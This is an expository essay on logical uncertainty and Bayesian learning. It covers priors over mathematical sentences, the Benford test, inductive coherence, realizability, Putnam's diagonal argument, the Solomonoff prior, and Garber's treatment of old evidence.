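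A prior that meets both conditions is easy to describe. We can list all the sentences that are true in some world of the required kind, choose one such world for each, and give the ith world weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ... sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. K combined with the axioms of arithmetic gets probability 0, since it is true only in worlds where some exception has no name.

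No program can approximate this prior, even in the limit. In higher-order logic, one sentence can express all the axioms of arithmetic. This sentence has positive probability, so a reasoner can condition on it, and the Gaifman condition still holds afterwards. If the language's only names for numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the conditioned prior must assign probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, by the argument given earlier for assignments coherent with PA. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such an assignment. But a program that approximated the prior could also approximate the conditional probabilities, by dividing one approximation by another, and an arithmetical formula can define any assignment that a program can approximate in the limit.

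### The price of believing true Π1 sentences

A limit-computable prior might still confirm the simplest generalisations. "This program never stops" is a Π1 sentence, because each step of the run can be checked. "This program stops on every input" is Π2, because for every input there must be a step at which the program stops. It seems reasonable that, if a program never stops, a reasoner who watches it run for longer and longer should approach certainty that it never will.

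In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this has a drawback, in a report that MIRI later released. Their theorem concerns a program that gives each sentence an endless series of estimates. It assumes that the estimates for every true Π1 sentence converge to 1, and that the estimates respect logic in the limit. For the proof below, respecting logic means that if the estimates converge to 1 on A, they also converge to 1 on whatever PA can derive from A, and that the estimates for A and not-A add up to 1 in the limit. Under these assumptions, some short, true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

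One self-referential sentence is enough for a proof. For a small number ε, let S be the sentence "for every n there is a stage k after n at which the estimate for S is below ε". Estimates are computable, so S is Π2.

Suppose S is false. Then after some stage n, the estimate for S never falls below ε. The statement that it never falls below ε after stage n is a true Π1 sentence, so its estimates converge to 1. This statement implies not-S, so the estimates for not-S also converge to 1, and those for S converge to 0. This contradicts the estimates for S staying at or above ε after stage n. S must therefore be true, which means that its own estimates fall below ε infinitely often. If they have a limit, it is at most ε. Replacing ε with 1/n inside the sentence gives a true sentence whose estimates, if they converge, converge to 0.

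This proof doesn't require the estimates for S to converge. A limit-computable prior's estimates must converge for every sentence, but such a prior can't assign probability 1 to all true Π1 sentences if it is also coherent with PA. This follows from the sorting argument if we let programs consult a device that solves the halting problem. Such programs can compute any limit-computable P to any accuracy by checking whether its estimates will ever again change by more than a given amount. A run that produces an output consults the device only finitely many times. Each answer is either "that program stops", which PA can prove if it is true, or "that program never stops", which is a Π1 sentence. If P assigned probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, it would therefore assign probability 1 to the correct output of every such run. P would then yield a sorter for sentences about these outputs, but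 that sorter would fail on a version of the program D that also consults the device.

Every limit-computable prior that is coherent with PA must give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. Demski's prior does this for every true Π1 sentence that PA can't prove, because the negation of each has some chance of being drawn first. This may seem too cautious about Goldbach's conjecture, if the conjecture is true but unprovable in PA.

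### Good limits and arbitrary estimates

A prior's limits put almost no constraint on the estimates a program gives along the way. One can alter any program that approximates Demski's prior so that it answers 0.99 to "the kth digit of π is a 7" until it has calculated the digit. Every limit stays the same, because the program eventually calculates every digit. But for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, it will go on answering 0.99 for longer than anyone could wait. The limit doesn't provide the sensible estimate of 1/10 either, because it has to be 0 or 1.

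*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) describes a related fault that appears even when a reasoner has unlimited time. If no axiom constrains a series of statements, and we condition Demski's prior on exactly 90% of them being true, each should have a probability of about 0.9. With 100 statements, however, the lottery in effect tosses a fair coin for each of the first 20 or so that it draws. By then about 10 are false, which is all the condition allows, so the other 80 must be true. The average is 90%, but the lottery tends to draw statements with short descriptions first, and those get a probability of about 0.5.

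Hahn's own example has 10¹⁰⁰ statements, so only a few of them have short descriptions. The prior then assigns high probability to exceptions to a broad trend occurring mostly among the statements that are easiest to write down, even if these have no logical connection to anything else. One proposed repair was to condition instead on the sentence that a statement drawn by the lottery is true with probability 90%, but the language cannot refer to the lottery's weights.

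### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) turned the demand for sensible early estimates into a precise test. The test uses the powers of 3 written 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and nobody is likely ever to learn the first digit of the resulting number.

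Without better information about 3↑ⁿ3, the sensible estimate of the chance that its leading digit is a 1 is still log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2). For the powers of 3, these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers begin with a 1. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives leading digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

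A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a given time bound and its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" converge to log₁₀(2) as n grows. This convergence is across different sentences, each of which gets only one estimate, whereas Demski's prior takes a limit over ever longer computation on a single sentence.

A program could pass the test by having the number 0.30103 written into it, so Garrabrant and colleagues define a general version. It covers any series of decidable sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin. If a short program can pick out a part of the series in which the proportion of truths is different, the series doesn't qualify. For example, a series that alternates between true and false doesn't qualify. Half its sentences are true, but 1/2 is a poor estimate for any of them because a very short program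 can pick out the true ones.

More exactly, a series is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every selecting program W, the proportion of truths among the first m sentences W selects differs from p by less than c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m. Here K(W) is the length of W in bits. The square roots match the size of the fluctuations in real coin tosses. The factor K(W) is included because, among many long programs, some will select an unusual sample by chance. To pass the general test, a program's estimates must converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p.

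The algorithm that passes looks for a good reference class. To estimate the Nth sentence, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, and so on, up to 1. It considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both select this sentence. X is a possible reference class, and Y is a possible way to narrow it. The algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs select, stopping at the first one it can't settle in the time allowed, and compares the proportion that are true with the value it is trying.

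The penalty for the pair is the larger of the length of X and the weighted gap between the proportion and the value. The weight increases with the number of settled sentences and decreases with the length of Y. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest penalty. The value's score is the highest of these penalties across all Y, and the algorithm outputs the value with the lowest score. If the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, a value close to p has a bounded score, because the program for the pattern is a good X for every Y. A value that stays away from p gets a higher and higher score, because when the same program is used as Y, the gap is weighted more heavily as the evidence grows.

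This proves that a computable method can find the right frequencies, but the running time is far too long for practical use. The step from the general test to the original one also depends on the conjecture that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say the main drawback is instead that the algorithm is not designed to obey the laws of probability in the limit.

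The 2015 version examines this point by adding pairs of negations to a sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged but moves it further down the list, where the algorithm has more time. The estimates for the resulting series converge to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. If it is undecidable, it isn't clear whether they converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any program could both pass the general test and converge to a coherent assignment.

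The priors of Demski and Hutter fail the test as they stand. Each sentence about a first digit is provable or refutable, so both priors give it probability 1 or 0 once conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic. A program that approximates Demski's prior gives intermediate values, but these need not approach 0.30103.

### Noticing logical patterns before finding the proofs

Frequencies are only one kind of pattern. Suppose that on each input, a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The statements "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, long before anyone can run f on n. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) set out to capture such patterns.

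Their criterion applies to a program that gives every sentence an estimate at each stage n. It considers series of sentences that some program can write out quickly, with the nth sentence ready in a time polynomial in n. There are three requirements:

- The estimates for a fixed contradiction tend to 0.
- If each sentence in a quick series provably implies the next, the stage-n estimate for the nth sentence converges.
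- If three quick series are such that, for every n, PA proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, the three stage-n estimates add up to 1 in the limit.

Most of the requirements' strength comes from the third. If one series is any quick series of theorems and the other two consist of contradictions, the stage-n estimate for the nth theorem must tend to 1, even if the shortest proofs grow so fast that the program could not have found them by stage n. Since a series may repeat one sentence forever, the same requirements make the limits coherent with PA. They constrain the stage at which the estimates improve, but a single stage may take exponential time or worse.

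Garrabrant and colleagues meet the criterion with a variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs instead of sentences. Each program runs on random input and outputs a possibly infinite list of claims. The procedure accepts the whole list if it is consistent with PA and everything accepted earlier, and otherwise discards it. An approximation runs each program for a limited time and searches for contradictions up to a limited length. Its estimates converge to the variant's probabilities as these limits grow.

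Drawing programs helps because one program can list a whole series of theorems, whereas in Demski's original lottery each theorem has to come up separately. Such a program has a fixed chance of coming up on each draw, so it is almost certain to be drawn eventually. Its list contains only theorems, so it never conflicts with a consistent set of earlier claims. At late enough stages, the approximation will have found the contradictions in any rival lists drawn before this program, and it will accept each new theorem as the program produces it, without waiting for a proof.

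The criterion doesn't require the estimates to match frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to assign probability 1/10 to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π being a 7. The variant probably fails to learn even the frequency of an ordinary coin. Suppose the reasoner conditions on a long record of tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A program that makes a claim about every toss survives only if all its claims are right, so the total weight of such programs shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each toss.

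A program that outputs claims only about tosses after the first N can't contradict the record of those N tosses. It only has to contain a description of N, whose length grows far more slowly than N. After enough tosses, these programs outweigh the ones that output claims about every toss, and their claims about the next toss don't depend on the record. This is not quite a proof, because programs that output claims about only some of the tosses also have weight, but it is hard to see how they would reverse the result.

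By 2016, one algorithm could learn frequencies and another could respect logical relations between sentences it had not yet settled. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that combining the two abilities had proved difficult. Logical induction later did both, with an algorithm that does not update a prior by conditioning.

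## Why does Bayesian learning need the truth among its hypotheses?

The second obstacle also arises outside mathematics, with ordinary data. Suppose a reasoner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol before seeing it. Each hypothesis in the prior is a rule for making these predictions, such as "every symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3" or "the symbols are the binary digits of π". Realizability is the assumption that one of these rules generates the data and has positive prior probability. One guarantee of Bayesian learning holds without this assumption, but it covers much less than people usually want from learning.

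### A guarantee that holds on any data

The reasoner's probability for a stretch of data x is a weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it:

M(x) = π(h₁)h₁(x) + π(h₂)h₂(x) + π(h₃)h₃(x) + ...

Here π(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(x) is the probability that h assigns to x. Statisticians call M a Bayesian mixture. The reasoner predicts the next symbol by conditioning M on the data so far, which is equivalent to averaging the hypotheses' predictions with weights that shift towards whichever hypotheses have predicted best.

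A common way to score predictions is log loss, which is −log₂(p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to what happened. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and 3 bits for 1/8. The cumulative loss is the sum of the losses on successive predictions. The probabilities that the mixture gives to the successive outcomes in x multiply to M(x), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the mixture's cumulative loss on x is −log₂ M(x).

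No term in the sum for M(x) is negative, so M(x) is at least π(h)h(x) for any single hypothesis h. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ h(x) − log₂ π(h).

The mixture's loss exceeds the loss of a hypothesis h by at most −log₂ π(h) bits. If h has a prior π(h) of 1/8, this is 3 bits. Sterkenburg (2026) emphasises in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound does not grow with the length of the data and applies to every sequence. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of their probabilities as the reasoner's trust in them. The bound holds even if none of the experts is right.

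In the first sealed-computer example, a program that always shows 1 and a program that tosses a fair coin each had a prior of 1/2. If the screen shows ten 1s, the constant program has zero loss. The mixture gave the ten 1s a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1024, so its loss is just under 1 bit, most of it from the first three symbols.

The guarantee is only relative, however. If every hypothesis predicts badly, the mixture may do almost as badly as the best of them.

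### What changes if one of the hypotheses is true

Suppose the data come from a hypothesis h with a prior of 1/8. No predictor can have a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities, so at each step the mixture's expected loss is at least that of h, and strictly greater unless the two make the same prediction. But the expected excess, summed over all steps, can't be more than 3 bits. The excess per step must therefore shrink towards zero, and the mixture's predictions must approach the true probabilities.

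If h is false, the mixture can do better than h on some stretches and worse on others, so its total excess loss can stay below 3 bits forever even though their predictions keep differing. Realizability matters because it makes the limit on total excess loss also limit how often and how far the mixture's predictions can differ from the true probabilities.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, known as merging of opinions. If every event that has positive probability under a probability assignment P also has positive probability under another assignment Q, then as both are conditioned on more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities over all events tends to 0, with probability 1 according to P. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes this difference as their maximal disagreement. It covers questions about the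 whole infinite future, such as whether the proportion of 1s tends to 1/2, as well as the next symbol.

Realizability guarantees that the theorem applies. If P is the true hypothesis h and Q is the mixture, Q gives every event at least π(h) times the probability that P gives it. So every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q.

The phrase "with probability 1 according to P" is important. For example, suppose two hypotheses, h and a rival, have equal priors and are both certain that the first symbol is a 1. After that, h gives the nth symbol a probability of 1 − 1/n of being a 1. The rival is certain of a 1 everywhere except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability 1/2. If the data are all 1s, h becomes almost certain of each new symbol, but the mixture does not. Just before each later power of 2, the rival has about 2/3 of the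 weight, so the mixture gives a 1 there a probability of only about 2/3.

The theorem still holds here, because h gives probability 0 to an endless run of 1s. But the example shows that a mixture can fail to converge on a particular sequence even though one of its hypotheses converges. Sterkenburg likewise says that convergence on every such sequence would be too much to hope for, and relies on the loss bound instead.

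A reasoner can sometimes predict well without giving the truth positive prior probability. Suppose it spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin, so that each exact bias has probability 0. After k heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to the coin's true bias. This works because the prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true bias. Full merging still fails, because if the coin is fair, the proportion of heads tends to exactly 1/2 with probability 1, but the reasoner always gives that outcome probability 0.

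### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The trouble is much worse if no hypothesis is close to the truth. Suppose a reasoner watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and gives each a prior of 1/2. A head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in its favour, and each tail halves them. After H heads and T tails, the odds are 2ᴴ⁻ᵀ to 1.

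The difference H − T goes up or down by 1 with each toss, with equal probability. This is a simple random walk, which visits every integer infinitely often with probability 1. When heads lead by 10, the odds favor the 2/3 hypothesis by 1,024 to 1, so the reasoner gives it a probability just above 0.999. When tails lead by 10, the reasoner gives the 1/3 hypothesis the same probability. The reasoner will therefore become this confident in each hypothesis infinitely often.

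One side takes an average of 100 tosses to gain a lead of 10. More data make the reasoner more extreme, because the lead tends to grow with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that the reasoner gives one hypothesis a probability above 0.999, and after a million tosses the chance is over 99%. Each reversal is certain to come eventually, but the average wait is infinite. At a typical moment, the reasoner is nearly certain and its beliefs show no sign of a problem.

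The loss bound still holds, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit, but both hypotheses predict poorly. On evenly balanced data, each loses about 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2. Over 10,000 tosses, the mixture typically loses about 800 bits more than that predictor.

Giving the fair coin even a small prior probability would solve the problem. With a prior of 0.01, the fair coin would usually have nearly all the posterior probability after a few hundred tosses.

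With independent tosses of a fair coin, the lead swings back and forth forever only because 1/3 and 2/3 are equally far from 1/2. If we replace 2/3 with 0.6, the reasoner becomes certain of 0.6, which is false but predicts a fair coin better than 1/3 does. If the data are less regular, the swings can return without a tie. Suppose the proportion of heads alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 from one stretch to the next, with each stretch ten times as long as everything before it. Each new stretch then outweighs the earlier evidence, and the reasoner switches hypotheses every time, even if we adjust the two hypotheses slightly.

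### Calibration, hidden quantities, causes and actions

Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong without realizability, and the coin shows two of them: poor calibration and poor estimates of averages. A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives probability 2/3 happen about 2/3 of the time. This reasoner spends long periods giving heads a probability of almost 2/3, but only about half of those tosses land heads. If each head pays a prize, the reasoner's estimate of the average payment is often wrong by about a sixth of the prize. We can make that error as large as we like by raising the prize, because the log loss does not depend on the prize's size.

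Some failures can occur even when the predictions are excellent. Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, and every hypothesis in the prior treats it as accurate. The reasoner may learn to predict the readings very well, but its estimate of the actual temperature will stay two degrees too high. Statisticians call a quantity like the actual temperature, which affects the data but does not appear in them, a latent variable.

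A similar difficulty arises when a prior omits the true causal explanation. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, but a prior might contain only hypotheses in which ice cream sales cause drownings or drownings cause ice cream sales. Either kind can match the recorded figures exactly. But the first kind wrongly implies that banning ice cream would prevent drownings, and more records of the same sort would not correct that error.

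Good predictions, as measured by log loss, do not guarantee good actions either. If the reasoner buys tickets that pay $1 on heads, each priced at the probability it assigns to heads, it will often pay about 66 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents on average. Someone who refused to bet would do better. For choices whose consequences depend on what the agent does, Demski and Garrabrant know of no optimality results that don't assume realizability.

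### Putnam's argument

All these failures come from missing hypotheses, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no computable prior is large enough to avoid them, even if the data follow a pattern that a program could produce. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any body of data confirms any prediction. Putnam thought that an adequate method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method of Carnap's kind can do both.

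The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it. A second program asks the predictor which first symbol is less likely, and writes that symbol. It then gives the predictor this one-symbol sequence, writes whichever symbol the predictor now considers less likely, and continues in this way forever. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. (A program can't always tell which of two almost equal probabilities is smaller. It can always find a symbol whose probability is at most 0.51, and this is good enough.)

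The predictor loses at least 0.97 bits on every symbol, so its total loss grows without limit. But by the loss bound, a mixture that gave the sequence a positive prior probability π(h) would never lose more than −log₂ π(h) bits in total. So every computable prior gives probability 0 to at least one computable sequence, as Gaifman and Snir's construction also showed. We could add that sequence to the prior, but the larger prior would also be computable, so it would miss another sequence.

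The sequence that a prior misses can be simple. Neth gives the example of a prior that treats the symbols as independent tosses of a fair coin. This prior always gives both symbols probability 1/2, so if the second program writes a 0 whenever there is a tie, the program produces an endless string of 0s. Each prior has to miss its own sequence, but another computable prior could assign that sequence probability 1 from the start.

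Carnap replied that a method doesn't need to detect every computable pattern, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Putnam had argued that scientists could use their existing methods to establish a law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are all red, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap answered that no physicist would take this law seriously, and he wanted to consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. This restriction avoids Putnam's argument, but the resulting method no longer covers all computable patterns, so a reasoner using it would again depend on the truth being among a limited set of hypotheses.

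Putnam thought his argument did not apply to another method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and always accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and never abandon it. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam is comparing a general scheme with a specific method. Once we specify which hypotheses people propose and when, the scheme becomes a specific method too, and Putnam's construction defeats any such method that a program can carry out. If we leave the proposals open, we should also allow Bayesians to leave their priors open, and then neither approach has an advantage.

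### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff published the best-known attempt at a universal prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. Suppose we feed random bits into a universal computer, one that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior of a stretch of data x is the probability that the output begins with x. This equals the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over every input that produces x but would not if cut short, where L is the input's length in bits.

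If a 100-bit program writes an endless sequence, the sequence has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the loss bound, the Solomonoff prior loses at most 100 bits in total on that sequence. A program can also use the rest of its random input as coin tosses, so the prior includes every computable probabilistic process. Realizability therefore holds whenever the data come from a computable process, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

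Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, but Sterkenburg points out that convergence depends only on every computable hypothesis having some positive weight. A prior that favoured long programs over short ones for the first million positions on its list would converge too. Convergence therefore does not justify Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, although Solomonoff's supporters often present the prior as a justification of it.

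The Solomonoff prior satisfies Putnam's first condition, so it must violate the second. A direct mixture of all computable hypotheses would have the same problem, because no program can list exactly the programs that never stop producing symbols. Solomonoff and Levin's construction makes a complete list possible by also including programs that get stuck, but the probabilities of the two possible next symbols can then add up to less than 1, because the output may stop.

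A program can approximate the prior from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding 2⁻ᴸ for each input of length L that produces x. The total never falls and converges to the correct value, but nothing indicates how much remains to be added.

Predictions are harder to compute than the prior. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the prior of the data followed by a 1, divided by the prior of the data alone. As the approximations to both numbers rise, their ratio may go up or down, so it is only limit-computable. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate these predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a program could, we could write 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, write a 0 there instead, and repeat this forever. Each wait would end, because a sequence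 that continued with only 1s would be computable, and the predictor would learn it. The whole sequence would therefore be computable, but the predictor would favour the wrong symbol infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence.

The larger class of limit-computable predictors does not contain its own universal member either, because Putnam's construction still works if the second program can consult a device that solves the halting problem. Sterkenburg notes that the same is true at every higher level of computability.

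### Universal reliability and universal optimality

A defender of the Solomonoff prior can say that it was never meant to assume a computable world. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) separates two goals. A universally reliable method predicts nearly as well as if it knew the process behind the data, whatever that process is. A universally optimal method predicts nearly as well as any other possible method, whatever the data. The loss bound supports the second goal, since it applies to every sequence, including uncomputable ones. Demski and Garrabrant similarly hold that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses actions using a Solomonoff-style prior, assumes that its rivals are computable, but not necessarily that the world is.

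This is an advantage for prediction, but Sterkenburg objects that the comparison is between methods of different kinds. If a possible method has to be computable, the Solomonoff predictor is not one. If we allow methods that we can only approximate, we still have to stop approximating at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, we have no procedure to follow. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right and that there can be no universal prediction method.

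Even the ideal version of AIXI has no comparable guarantee for its actions. Two optimality results both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if its environment comes from the Solomonoff prior itself, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as almost true by definition. The second is that a partly randomised version of AIXI eventually acts optimally in any environment that a probabilistic program could generate.

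Neth raises a different problem, which concerns two standard replies to critics of the Solomonoff prior. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. After ten 0s, one version may predict another 0 while a second predicts a 1. The usual reply is that all versions give positive probability to the same events, so by the merging theorem their differences disappear with enough data. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and the usual reply is that we can use a computable approximation.

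Neth argues that these two replies don't work together. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between approximations. The merging theorem then no longer applies. Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if some event has positive probability for one reasoner and probability 0 for another, the first must give positive probability to the possibility that their maximal disagreement tends to 1 as they see the same data.

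For example, suppose Ann gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to an endless string of 0s, while Bob is certain of the fair coin. If the data are all 0s, Ann becomes almost certain that every later symbol will be 0, while Bob still gives this probability 0. Their beliefs move further apart as they see more data, and Ann gave this outcome a probability of at least 1/2 from the start.

We could accept only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events. Neth replies that these approximations would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, although the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might instead treat the uncomputable prior as the reasoner's real belief and the approximation as a way of reporting it. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical reasoner whose predictions all come from a computable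 process.

Aiming to approximate an ideal also gives little guidance. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of the Solomonoff prior, if we choose the universal computer and the time limit to suit it. On this view, it is more useful to ask what a particular prior assumes and whether those assumptions fit the data.

### When no prior could include the truth

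In many applications, the realizability assumption is false but harmless. A statistician who models people's heights with a bell curve knows the curve is not exactly right. But a better prior could include the true distribution, or something very close to it, and the statistician can add hypotheses if the predictions turn out badly. Demski and Garrabrant call realizability a technical convenience in cases like this. A proof that assumes it may still be a good guide to what happens when it is nearly true.

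In other cases, no choice of prior would make the assumption true. Suppose the sealed computer contains a copy of the reasoner's own prediction program and always shows the symbol to which the program gives the lower probability. Somebody could build this with an ordinary computer, but any computable prior the reasoner uses will give the computer's output zero probability. If the reasoner changes its prior and the copy changes with it, the new prior will give the new output zero probability too.

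The same difficulty can arise even when no one has designed the environment to cause it. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they are trying to understand. Such an agent would have to fit a complete model of the world, including itself, inside a small part of that world. AIXI avoids this only because it is far larger than any environment it considers. Players who learn about one another in a game face a version of this problem, called the grain of truth problem, because each player's behaviour depends on predictions about the others.

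In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2023) shares Lopez-Wild's objection to norms of rationality that no computable agent could follow. If they are right, a rational agent can't be obliged to have a prior that includes every computable process. One could instead allow less specific hypotheses, such as sets of probability distributions, but a standard Bayesian hypothesis has to assign an exact probability to everything the reasoner might observe.

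Mathematics is one of the cases in which no computable prior could include the truth. The statistician can add the missing distribution, and the coin-watcher can add the fair coin, but a reasoner that learns theorems of PA has no computable hypothesis to add that agrees with all of them. Its beliefs about unproved sentences can swing back and forth, as the coin-watcher's did.

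## What goes wrong when a computable reasoner conditions on theorems?

A reasoner that gives up coherence with PA can keep most of the Bayesian method by remaining propositionally coherent and conditioning on each new theorem as evidence. Philosophers developed this idea to explain how a rational person can be unsure of a logical truth, and their case for it is good.

### Implications as facts to be learned

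*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of the 1967 paper) starts from the complaint that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the usual theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Under Hacking's alternative, a reasoner has to respect only the implications it already knows. Its probability for "A or B" must equal the sum of its probabilities for A and B once it learns that A and B are incompatible, but not before.

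Hacking argues that this doesn't excuse people who never bother to think. He relies on Good's theorem that a reasoner who can get free information before a decision never expects to do worse by using it, and expects to do better if the information might change the decision. Suppose the reasoner wins a dollar for correctly saying whether a digit of π is odd or even. A guess wins 50 cents on average and knowing the digit wins the whole dollar, so the reasoner should calculate the digit if that costs less than 50 cents. The 87,653rd digit is worth calculating because it costs almost nothing, but no budget would be enough to calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th.

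Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) came to the same problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians can't easily account for this. If the oddity already has probability 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so old evidence can never support a new theory.

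Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he made a logical discovery, that the theory entails the oddity. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make such a discovery. Garber therefore treats "h entails e" as a separate sentence, whose truth value is not determined by truth tables alone, and has the reasoner condition on it.

He also considers a method in which a reasoner who discovers that h entails e sets P(e given h) to 1 and adjusts its other beliefs until they are coherent. But this doesn't determine whether the probability of h should rise, fall or stay the same. It also has no effect in the case of Mercury, where P(e given h) was already 1.

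For "entails" to deserve its name, Garber adds one rule:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

It follows that a reasoner who is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, is also certain of B. Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this rule while giving almost every entailment a probability strictly between 0 and 1. (The exception is the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction, which gets 0.) He also proves that the discovery of an entailment can support a theory, and gives an example in which e is already certain:

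| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on "h entails e" raises the probability of the theory h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. But if we change the top row to 0.1 and 0.3, and the bottom row to 0.3 and 0.3, all the rules still hold, and the same discovery lowers the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.25. The rules allow old evidence to support a new theory but don't explain why it should. Garber accepts that only historical work could show whether scientists' actual beliefs had the right pattern.

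Garber compares his version of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator rather than a scientific robot that can reason about everything in one universal language. The user enters only the hypotheses, evidence and entailments that matter to the problem. If that list is finite, computability is no obstacle, because some program has the right answers written into it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise allow that conditioning on proofs might work if we restrict the subject and choose a sensible prior. The serious difficulty arises for a reasoner that needs beliefs about every sentence of arithmetic.

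### A reasoner made of coin tosses

One simple example is a reasoner that treats each basic sentence of arithmetic as a separate toss of a fair coin. A sentence is basic if it is an equation or begins with "for all" or "there is". Every other sentence combines basic ones using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The probability of any sentence is therefore the fraction of rows in its truth table on which it is true, which a program can calculate exactly. These probabilities are propositionally coherent, and only truth-table contradictions get probability zero, so the reasoner can condition on any theorem.

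This reasoner begins with no knowledge of arithmetic and is supposed to acquire it from theorems. Suppose somebody shows it a proof of "Goldbach's conjecture implies 1 + 1 = 2", which is a theorem because 1 + 1 = 2 is a theorem and anything implies a theorem. Before seeing the proof, the reasoner gave probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of truth and falsehood for the two sentences. It now rules out the combination in which Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1 + 1 = 2 is false. The conjecture is true in only one of the three remaining combinations, which are equally likely, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

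The next theorem is "Goldbach's conjecture implies 1 + 2 = 3", then "Goldbach's conjecture implies 1 + 3 = 4", and so on. Each theorem halves the odds of the conjecture, so after ten of them its probability has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1025. The reasoner is more than 99.9% sure that Goldbach's conjecture is false, although it has seen only true statements that have no bearing on the conjecture.

Theorems of the form "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then 2 + 1 = 3" have the opposite effect if each uses an equation that is new to the reasoner. Ten of these bring the odds back to even, and ten more raise the conjecture's probability to 1024/1025.

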